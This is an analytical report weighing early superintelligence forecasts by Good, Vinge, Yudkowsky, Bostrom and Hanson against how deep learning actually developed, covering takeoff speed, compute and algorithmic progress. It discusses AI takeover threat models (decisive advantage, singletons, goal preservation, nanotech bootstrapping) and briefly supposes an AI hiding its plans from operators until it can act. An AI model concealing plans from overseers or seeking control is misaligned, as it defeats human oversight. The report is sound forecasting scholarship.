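# How the assumptions of early superintelligence scenarios fared once deep learning arrived

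## What did the early scenarios claim, and how can they be scored?

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. In the 1990s, a small group of writers began to describe how one would arrive and what people should do about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote the most influential accounts. They took seriously the possibility that a superintelligence would emerge suddenly and leave a single system in charge, with little chance to correct a mistake.

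"Early scenarios" here means accounts of this kind from about 1990 to 2014, before deep learning dominated AI. In deep learning, developers train large neural networks on data, so the system learns its abilities instead of having programmers write them by hand. The leading AI systems of 2026 are all built this way. The technology that the scenario writers forecast has therefore arrived, at least in part, through a method few of them had in mind.

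### The writers and where they argued

The central idea predates the scenarios. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that an "explosion" would follow once a machine could design a better machine. He added that it might end in utopia or extermination, so people had to give the machines the aim of serving them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, a definition that later writers adopted. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He also guessed that if engineers could build a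 machine of ordinary human intellect at all, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent, which implies that machines would soon pass the human level.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the intelligence explosion its popular name, the Singularity. He used the word in *Omni* magazine in January 1983 and made the full case in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes to it, including computer networks and biology, and suspected that amplifying human minds would be easier than building pure AI. Later writers focused mostly on AI and kept his picture of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

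Much of the argument then moved to email. The Extropians list gathered people who hoped technology would remake human life, and SL4, Yudkowsky's own list, took the Singularity as its starting point. The messages are useful because people wrote more bluntly there than in papers. In this report, a hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human level to far beyond it in hours, days or weeks. A soft takeoff takes years or decades. In April 2002 a member of the Extropians list described the hardest takeoff he knew of, in which an AI writes all the necessary software itself in the last few minutes before the Singularity, and credited the idea to "Eliezer et al". Yudkowsky (April 2002) replied on the list. He objected to another part of the story, in which the AI moves everybody into a simulation without asking, but did not dispute the timescale.

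Yudkowsky also wrote longer texts alongside the lists. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out his design features for a benevolent AI. Friendly AI is his term for an AI whose goals are designed to be good for people and to stay that way as it changes itself. His best-known statement of the whole case is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 and Oxford University Press published in 2008.

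Bostrom came to the subject through academic philosophy. His paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" dates from 1998, and over the next fourteen years he wrote on existential risk, singletons and the goals of artificial agents. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew this work together. In the review *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015), a science policy researcher, ranked the book the best work on the issues to date.

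Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had the most sustained public dispute, on a blog in late 2008. The posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of more than 700 pages. "Foom" is slang for very fast self-improvement.

### The standard scenario

Combined, these texts describe a chain of events. A small team writes a seed AI, a hand-designed program meant to understand and rewrite its own code until it becomes superintelligent. By improving itself, it abruptly passes human level. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project or system to take control of the world if it chose. Its goals, good or bad, become permanent. It gains physical power through molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposed machines that build products by placing atoms or molecules precisely.

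The assumption that a small team could build advanced AI came late. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that a private effort would probably be too slow and that building a mind would take an industry, with an open-source core that volunteers would improve as they did Linux. He reversed this view in a note added after he founded the institute, saying that a better understanding of seed AI might let a private research team do the job with far fewer resources. Wei Dai (2025), who had argued against the institute's plan at the time, recalls in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the plan was for a small team to aim for speed and secrecy.

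The abruptness rests on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI improves AI and the improved AI does the next round. In a message to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (February 2002) separated a weak form from a strong one. Human culture is an example of the weak form, since each generation adds knowledge that makes more knowledge easier to find, but the brain doing the work stays the same. In the strong form, the improver itself improves. He concluded that past cases of weak improvement are a poor guide to the strong form, so nobody could safely assume that a self-improving AI would grow at least exponentially at first, or at most exponentially later.

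Bostrom's book puts the same question as a fraction. In Brundage's summary, growth in intelligence depends on "optimization power" (the effort applied) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard improvement is):

dI/dt = O / R

At first the developers supply the effort O. Past a "crossover point" the system supplies most of it, and O rises with intelligence I. If O is proportional to I while R stays fixed, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and growth is linear. The formula alone therefore does not predict an explosion. Whether one occurs depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, and the writers had analogies and very little data on that. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding of "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

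The decisive advantage depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. If one project leads its nearest rival by six months and takeoff lasts a week, the leader will have a superintelligence while the rival is still working on an ordinary program. Bostrom calls the likely end state a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If takeoff lasts ten years, six months is the kind of lead that companies gain and lose all the time.

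The claim that an AI's goals would be permanent rests on a separate argument. Many people told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a machine able to edit its own code could remove any constraint. In the draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that being able to change one's goals gives one no motive to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. By the same reasoning, an AI with bad goals would have no motive to change them. Bostrom generalised the argument as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources, survival and the preservation of their present goals. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

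In 1999, Yudkowsky saw nanotechnology as a rival danger, and he wanted a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, before nanotechnological war could destroy humanity. By the 2008 chapter, nanotechnology had become the AI's tool. A fast mind works out how proteins fold, has laboratories make some to its design, and bootstraps from those to working nanomachines in perhaps a week. This step matters to the chain because, without some such shortcut, a system that thinks a million times faster than people still has to wait for factories.

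So only some of these claims depend on the others. The argument that a capable system with badly chosen goals is dangerous doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or nanotechnology, and Brundage thought Bostrom's work on it was useful even if no dominant superintelligence ever arose. The singleton claim depends on both, or on something else with the same effect. The claim that designers get only one attempt also depends on speed, since people may be able to stop a system that goes wrong over several years. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of the institute, said he feared every kind of hard takeoff because nobody could correct its course or reverse it.

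The policy proposals followed from the scenarios' assumptions. If a few programmers could build a superintelligence and a deadline was near, a few rich donors were enough and public attention was mostly a hazard. *The Plan to Singularity* expressed hope for wealthy believers in Silicon Valley and "no interference from politicians", and discussed moving the project to Australia or China if American law became awkward. Vinge dismissed bans because advances in automation gave such a large competitive advantage that prohibiting them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Yudkowsky expected an AI's goals to be permanent, so he argued that safety must be solved before launch, ideally with something like the formal proofs engineers use to check computer chips. Bostrom saw a winner-takes-all ending as possible and asked for cooperation between projects and for a principle that superintelligence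 should serve all of humanity. Brundage complained that Bostrom gave little idea of how to get competing companies to do either.

### Objections from the time

Hanson challenged the assumption that a small team could gain a runaway lead. In November 2008 he imagined a company called UberTool, which uses a set of tools to improve those same tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to emerge suddenly and take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed such a programme for computers in 1962 and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Although Engelbart had foreseen the future in remarkable detail, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small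 insights as well as the few big ones a brilliant group might have, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community.

Hanson thought lopsided victories were possible, since one form of life seems to have wiped out every other on Earth. But farming and industry spread far more evenly, and he thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He believed this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term.

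In a June 2002 exchange on SL4, Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente, said he expected an AI to understand human knowledge well before it could drastically rewrite its own source code (Goertzel 2002, *Seed AI*). He argued that programming takes more complex inference than ordinary conversation, and that people learn it largely by reading other people's code. Yudkowsky found this "extremely odd", arguing that an AI has direct access to source code and can experiment on it all day, whereas human language refers to a world the AI has never touched. Both agreed that if Yudkowsky was right about the order, the step from human level to vastly superhuman would be shorter.

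Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a third kind of objection in May 2011, in a call and emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication. He could imagine a sudden jump but doubted that it had to involve a program rewriting itself and acting on the world. Computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight by running procedures that people already understood. A powerful AI might likewise resemble Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but does not drive the car. Tallinn replied that such a system is unstable, because someone need only attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out.

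Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, was on the same call. He went further than Karnofsky and suspected that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". He also wondered whether Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's view of intelligent systems. Tallinn thought such companies were unlikely to do that, with the possible exception of Google.

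Brundage's review adds two doubts about the explosion itself. Katja Grace, a researcher who studied the book closely, found surprisingly little evidence that more effort reliably speeds up technological progress, which is a doubt about the numerator in Bostrom's fraction. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, raised the possibility that progress might stall because problems get exponentially harder for machines as well as people.

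### What deep learning is

Writers on machine intelligence considered neural networks from the start. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, a report for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) described two ways to make a computer behave intelligently. One was to build a model of the nervous system, and the other was to analyse a problem and write a program that solves it. Burck judged the second more productive "so far", but Good favoured the first. He expected his machine to contain a very large artificial neural net, and its instructors to teach it by reward and punishment, much as they would a child.

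A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it, called weights. At first the weights are random and the output is rubbish. Training consists of showing the network an example, measuring the error of its answer with a formula called the loss, L, and working out for each weight w whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss. Each weight then moves a small step in the helpful direction:

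w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model the example is a stretch of text, the task is to predict the next fragment, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that really came next. Further training on human ratings, or on tasks with checkable answers, then shapes how the model behaves. At no point does anyone write down the rules of grammar or chess. The ability ends up spread across the weights, where even the people who trained the system can't simply read it off.

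Deep learning needs a lot of data and a lot of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Both had become cheap enough by 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, and the runner-up's was about 26. Within a few years speech recognition and translation had also adopted deep learning, and from about 2018 researchers applied it to very large collections of text, which produced today's language models. Bostrom's book appeared two years after the 2012 contest, though most of its ideas are older.

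### Rules for scoring

Each claim needs its author's own words and a date. This matters most for Yudkowsky, whose views changed. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that building it would have been a disaster. He decided he should have said, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and called his writing from 2002 and 2003 doubtful. It would be unfair to judge his later views by *The Plan to Singularity*, but leaving it out would be too generous, because a writer's abandoned forecasts are part of the evidence on how well people forecast this subject.

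A date may also be a target rather than a prediction. Yudkowsky set 2010 as a target and said in the same passage that it was not the most likely year. Good did make a forecast, giving odds that superintelligence would arrive in the twentieth century.

After the date comes surprise. How startled would someone who believed the scenario have been by what happened? Good, as it happens, supplied the right measure, which he called the weight of evidence:

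W = log [ P(outcome | scenario) / P(outcome | rival view) ]

Suppose that in 2008 a believer in a scenario would have given some development a 10% chance and a sceptic would have given it 40%. If the development then happened, the odds in favour of the scenario fall by a factor of four, which weakens it significantly but does not come close to refuting it. The writers seldom gave such probabilities, so we can estimate them only roughly from the texts.

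The formula should be compared with a rival forecast from the same date, since anyone can beat a 2002 forecast with 2026 knowledge. Goertzel and Yudkowsky's exchange on SL4 is nearly ideal for this, because they disagreed on the same day about a definite order of events. Language models wrote fluent prose before they wrote useful programs, and did both before they could do much to redesign themselves. Goertzel was closer to right, although neither man predicted in his message that both skills would come from training to predict text.

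Many of the claims are about what happens once a system reaches roughly human level and starts to improve itself. If no system has done this, those claims have not failed. Because this rule could excuse almost any forecast, scenarios are still scored on anything they implied about the period before that point, such as who would be building AI or how its abilities would develop.

Each claim gets one of four verdicts. A claim *held* if events matched it in substance as its author put it. It *held in part* if one substantial piece came true and another did not, or if the predicted result arrived by a different mechanism. It *failed* if its date passed or its condition occurred and the predicted thing did not happen. It is *open* if the condition it depends on has not yet occurred. The same verdicts apply to critics, who also made forecasts. In 2011, for example, Karnofsky told Tallinn that trial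 and error was unlikely to produce general intelligence, because it would seem to need a perfect simulation of the whole world, and that builders would probably have to understand and formalise intelligence first.

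## How was superintelligence supposed to be built, and how is AI built?

Karnofsky and the people he was arguing against believed that builders would have to understand intelligence before they could make it. Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI depended on this belief. He expected a few exceptional programmers to work out how thinking works, write it as code, and run it on fairly ordinary computers.

### A mind written by hand

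Yudkowsky (2001) described the plan most concretely in *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to the SL4 list from August 2001. (GISAI stands for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", his design document.) The programmers first get each part of the program working alone. Then they make the parts produce a single "choreographed" thought, choosing the thought beforehand and debugging the machinery until it comes out. Next they write symbols for concepts by hand, starting with "three billiard balls", then "three" and "four", then "number". Later they delete a symbol and put the program in a model world where that symbol would obviously be useful, to see whether the program forms it again unaided. Longer thoughts follow, at first about as complex as "See Spot run". Yudkowsky guessed that someone could teach the system tic-tac-toe partway through this sequence.

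The early versions would run in Flare, a programming language the institute meant to create. Yudkowsky called Flare necessary but warned against confusing the tool with the AI. Once the program could think a little, it would rewrite itself from Flare into machine code, and the programmers' job would start to resemble teaching. He believed he already knew how to do many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff. He worried that he couldn't tell which of them were necessary, so the takeoff might begin before all of them were done.

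Flare never came into general use, and nobody built the AI. Deep learning almost reverses the planned sequence. The teaching starts on the first day, with a network that contains no concepts, and no programmer ever writes a symbol for "three". The 2001 plan failed as a description of how advanced AI would come about. Yudkowsky has disowned his writing from that year, though, so his statements during and after the debate with Hanson are a fairer test.

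Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the computing power of a human brain. In December 2008, in a debate with Hanson that the two later published, Yudkowsky said that Moravec had forecast the machines well but had probably greatly overestimated the computing power needed. He suspected that one could build a mind roughly as formidable as a human's on a desktop computer of the day, or maybe one from 1996. He argued that evolution is a clumsy designer and that much of the brain's parallelism might only compensate for slow neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran at two billion cycles a second. He called this a rough guess with "no real numbers behind it".

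He was just as optimistic about the number of ideas still missing. At a public debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, he pointed out that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, and that its thirty thousand or so genes must specify the whole body. He concluded that the brain's design had to be simpler than Windows Vista. He estimated that AI needed about ten more insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality, and certainly more than one and fewer than a thousand.

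Hanson called the resulting picture the "brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, somebody writes the right sort of code and turns it on. The machine starts with hardly any knowledge, but its design is so good that it soon outcompetes the rest of the world. Hanson compared this to Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities with a handful of companions. He objected that it would take a whole series of powerful design ideas, all within easy reach. Yudkowsky replied that one or two might be enough.

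In 2008 Yudkowsky also described a trajectory he thought possible but unlikely, in which programmers with only partial insight build a mind that does many tasks well but can't do AI theory. It may already use huge amounts of hardware, and it improves fairly smoothly because the researchers keep pushing it along. To his credit, he said that if this happened, it would be to some degree "a hit against me". This trajectory is a good description of how AI developed in the decade after 2012.

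### The rival routes

Hanson argued that a mind is mostly content, such as facts, routines and strategies, that took a long time to accumulate. He compared it to a city like New York, which is powerful because millions of people do specific things there. A better street plan in the desert would not draw them away. He thought a new machine would be far behind humanity unless its builders could "somehow get what's in our head transferred over to them".

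Hanson's favoured example of how to do this was Cyc, a project led by Douglas Lenat to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand. To record that Bob is an engineer, someone links the entry for Bob to the entry for engineer by the relation "works as". A separate program then draws logical conclusions from millions of such links. Hanson argued in 2008 that people should keep entering knowledge by hand until the system could read and learn for itself.

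Yudkowsky gave Cyc almost no chance, and proposed testing it by replacing every English name in the program with a random label and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but he thought the rest of its supposed knowledge would vanish, because it had existed only in the minds of people reading the labels. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an online review of the debate's checkable predictions, gives him this point without much hesitation. Cyc's owners now advertise 25 million axioms, but Cyc failed as a route to general AI, and the leading AI systems don't need its axioms. Hanson acknowledged in 2011 that Cyc might hold too little information or hold it in the wrong format. A language model starts out under the conditions of Yudkowsky's test, since it receives words as arbitrary code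 numbers and has to learn from usage how they relate.

The other rival was whole-brain emulation. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to copy its connections, model how each kind of cell behaves, and run the copy on a computer, without needing to understand intelligence. Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to arrive first than hand-coded AI, while Yudkowsky expected AI to win. AI has won, and emulation of a human brain looks about as distant as it did in 2008. This forecast of Hanson's also failed, but that should count only slightly against him. If he gave AI a 45% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 80%, the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of less than two. Vinge's hunch that amplifying human minds would be easier than building pure AI has fared no better.

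Hanson backed two losing projects, but the general view behind them did well. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as writing that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing resources. Training on a large part of everything people have written is a way to move what is in human heads into a machine. Hanson's forecast was partly right, since he foresaw the importance of content and computing resources but was wrong about who would transfer the content, which the network learns by itself.

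### What deep learning needs

A developer starts with data. For a large language model, this means trillions of fragments of text. Engineers filter the text for quality and choose the proportions of code, science, conversation and other material. Increasingly, they add text that other models have generated for training. The research group Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, has revenue of more than $1 billion, and estimates that the leading labs themselves spend billions on data.

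Then comes compute. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in use and D is the number of text fragments. For each fragment, every weight costs about two operations when the network makes its prediction and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust it. A network with 500 billion weights in use, trained on 33 trillion fragments, comes to roughly 10^26 operations. A data centre with 25,000 chips, each managing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about four months. A good desktop from 2008, at perhaps fifty billion operations a second, would need some sixty million years.

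Developers pay for this because the return is predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues found that the loss falls as a small power of compute, roughly L ∝ C^(−0.05), so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Small reductions in loss have brought large gains in what models can do, and the curve has let companies estimate the gain before they spend the money. Their spending has grown accordingly. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023, which is about a ninetyfold rise on an annual basis.

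The last ingredient is refinement of the method, where Yudkowsky's claim that only a few insights were missing held in part. Epoch AI discusses a study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared older and newer designs at various scales. Two changes accounted for most of the measured gain in efficiency. One was the move to the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The other was the finding that developers had been making their networks too big for the amount of text they trained them on. The many other improvements in the study added little. So a short list of deep ideas, perhaps not far from Yudkowsky's ten, may explain much of the progress in design. But Epoch AI also argues that most of the overall gain in efficiency probably comes from better data, which is closer to Hanson's picture of many people slowly accumulating improvements.

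### Who expected neural networks?

Yudkowsky did not believe in old-fashioned symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules of logic, though critics sometimes say he did. In a 2008 essay, *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, he wrote that such systems would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. He didn't favour neural networks either, and treated the choice between the two as a false one. During the debate with Hanson he asked who would trust "a giant messy undocumented neural network", meaning a human brain running on a computer in a future economy full of better-designed minds. The phrase also describes the leading AI products of 2026 rather well.

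It is less clear what Yudkowsky said later, but his own account settles the main point. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023, he said he had doubted that deep learning would get from early successes such as computer Go to general intelligence, and he counted this among his wrong predictions. One critic claimed on an internet forum that around 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky had dismissed deep learning in a Facebook group and called symbolic approaches more promising. Other members asked for the post, and in January 2026 the critic found the old exchanges, admitted misremembering important details, and told readers to treat the recollection as unreliable, so it should carry no weight.

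Nearly everyone ignored neural networks for a long time, including the pseudonymous author gwern, who tries to explain why in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. According to gwern, while computers are weak and data is scarce, researchers can always do better by building human knowledge into their programs, so general learning methods look worst in exactly the years when the field decides what to fund. Without funding, nobody can run the failed experiments that would show how to make these methods work. Many of the key ideas were decades old by 2012, and by this account having them earlier would have changed little.

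If gwern is right, a brilliant team in a basement in 1990 would have lacked more than hardware. It could have had the correct idea and no way to tell it from the wrong ones. The closest recorded case to a brain in a basement is Alex Krizhevsky's winning network of 2012, which he trained in his bedroom in about a week on two gaming graphics cards. That network could only label photographs, and every large step since has taken far more compute.

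Moravec, whom Yudkowsky had corrected, was right to track computing power, but his forecast was too early, since the supercomputers of 2008 didn't think.

### Do algorithms matter more than compute?

The first good evidence for Yudkowsky's side of the argument came from Go. In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with the rules of the game and no human games. It played itself 4.9 million times in three days. Running on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, it then won 100 games to none against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It did this without the skill at Go that people had accumulated over centuries. Yudkowsky cited the result as evidence against Hanson, who replied that people could learn little about broad intelligence from one board game.

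Both had a point. In Go, design did matter more than content. But the single machine only played the matches, and OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training AlphaGo Zero had taken about 300,000 times as much compute as training Krizhevsky's network. Go is also unusual because its rules fully define the game, so a program can simulate it perfectly and generate as much practice data as its owner can pay for. Medicine and law can't be simulated this way. Developers have since applied similar self-training to mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, but they usually start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text.

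More recently, Anthropic released figures on how well its models predict text (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 described them in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in one training run.

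The comparison of OpenAI's models in the same post shows how this can happen. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss on OpenAI's own code after the first stage of training, 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. The difference came from what OpenAI did afterwards, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. GPT-4.5 scored 137, lower than o1, even though its loss after the first stage was clearly lower, at 0.876.

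The word "most" allows exceptions. Commenting on backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models had used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed that they had. Even so, the figures surprised people who had assumed the best models must come from the biggest training runs.

Other researchers have tried to measure the effect across the industry. They treat a better method as if it were extra hardware:

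effective compute = efficiency gain × actual compute

Epoch AI combines models' capability scores with estimates of their training compute, then works out statistically how much of the improvement the extra compute explains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's later best guess, which includes better data and the later stages of training, is tenfold, with a likely range from twofold to fiftyfold. These numbers are very uncertain, and published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, partly because companies rarely disclose their compute.

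Taken at face value, these figures imply that building AI in a basement could become feasible. A strong gaming computer today might perform 3 × 10^21 useful operations in a year, while a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 30,000 times as many. After just under six years of sixfold annual gains, a year on the same computer could be enough to train an equivalent model.

Many improvements help less on a small machine than on a large one, but that projection assumes they help equally. In the experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older type of network in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the same trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, although that is far beyond the data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*,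 adds that some innovations do nothing for a small run, or even make it worse. A basement team that had the Transformer would therefore have got only a fraction of the benefit it gives at large scale.

Finding the improvements costs compute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

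The exponents are a modelling choice, but the logic is simple: researchers without computers can't find out which of their ideas work. Give a team as much talent as a leading lab and one ten-thousandth of its compute, and by this formula it makes progress about a sixtieth as fast. Kaplan also regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. That is why a company can train its best models with less than outsiders expected and still spend $10 billion a quarter. (Whether AI can replace the labour in the formula is a question for the section on self-improvement, and how easily rivals copy an improvement matters for the section on dominant projects.)

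For a company that already owns a great deal of hardware, better algorithms can therefore matter most at the margin, but a basement computer isn't enough for anyone. Yudkowsky was largely right about the value of better algorithms, but wrong that a small team with modest machines would build the first advanced AI.

His desktop guess is harder to judge because it was about running a finished mind, not training one. Running a model takes far less computation than training it, about two operations per weight for each fragment of text. A 2008 desktop was in principle fast enough to run a model with 100 billion weights at one fragment every four seconds, but its memory was at least ten times too small. Small models keep getting better. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights that does substantially better than the much larger GPT-3 on a broad test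 of knowledge. Nobody knows how small a mind of human ability could be, so that part of the guess remains open. Even if such a mind could run on an old desktop, developing it would probably take a data centre.

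## Did AI reach human level in one jump?

Companies that spend billions on data centres need something to sell, so they have released a series of models, each somewhat better than the last. In the early scenarios, by contrast, AI would have almost no effect on the economy for a long time, and then cross the whole range of human ability before most people noticed it was close.

### Why the scenarios expected a leap

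A member of an email list complained that a fast Singularity assumed a lot of "friggin magic". Yudkowsky (May 2001) replied that an AI past a certain threshold "flashes off to superintelligence in relatively short order". He described the alternative as AI reaching human level and then staying there for fifty years, which he called silly and "screamingly anthropomorphic".

His 2008 chapter gave a reason. People think of the village idiot and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. On a scale that also has room for mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost the same point. An AI creeping steadily up that scale would look stupid for years, then pass from below the idiot to above Einstein in perhaps a month. (He doubted that the creep would be so steady, because he expected self-improvement to speed it up.)

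Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the argument: the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. He concluded that a small change in a mind's design can sometimes bring a huge range of new abilities at once.

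Bostrom similarly wrote in *Superintelligence* that anyone who built an AI that understood natural language as well as an adult would in all likelihood have one that could do everything else people can do, or be "a very short step" away. Understanding ordinary sentences seems to require knowledge of almost everything they might be about.

### A worse version first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued against the leap in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, he wrote, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that one will already be good enough to transform the economy. As a test, he predicted that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Annual growth would then stay at around 19 per cent for several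 years on its way from 3 per cent to 100. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He argued that an AI built with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the final system's ability, and that even 95 per cent of the ability might have very little of the effect. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which do not build spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Similarly, an AI that can hide most of its plans from its operators has to wait until it can hide all of them before it acts. He added that regulators can keep a nearly finished technology off the market, so self-driving cars might work for years without changing the economy.

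Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, not for producing technology, so a simple change that would have made them far better engineers could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight once it does. AI companies are already looking for anything that makes their products more useful, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain.

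In their exchange with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued about Go, the best recent example of a jump. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo rating scale. AlphaGo's self-taught successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or sixteen years of ordinary progress in about five. After allowing for hardware and for flaws in the ratings, he estimated that it came roughly ten years ahead of schedule. He thought this was possible because few people had been trying to build better Go programs. He also thought that jumps become rarer as an industry grows around a technology, and that deep learning was already "scaling up rapidly in an increasingly predictable way".

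Yudkowsky thought GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a car that can handle 99 per cent of road situations and is therefore "economically almost worthless". He was wrong about the market for incomplete AI, as customers now pay for models that still make mistakes because a person can often correct the output. Christiano's growth test, however, remains open because world output has not yet doubled within any four-year period, let alone within a single year.

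### The Olympiad bet

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view gave no predictions about anything before the end. Later in 2021 they found a prediction they disagreed on: whether an AI could win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave this an 8 per cent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so Yudkowsky won the bet (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). By Good's measure of evidence, the result at least doubles the odds on Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's, which is a useful but modest update. Yudkowsky had claimed only that Christiano was too confident gold wouldn't happen, not that it was likely.

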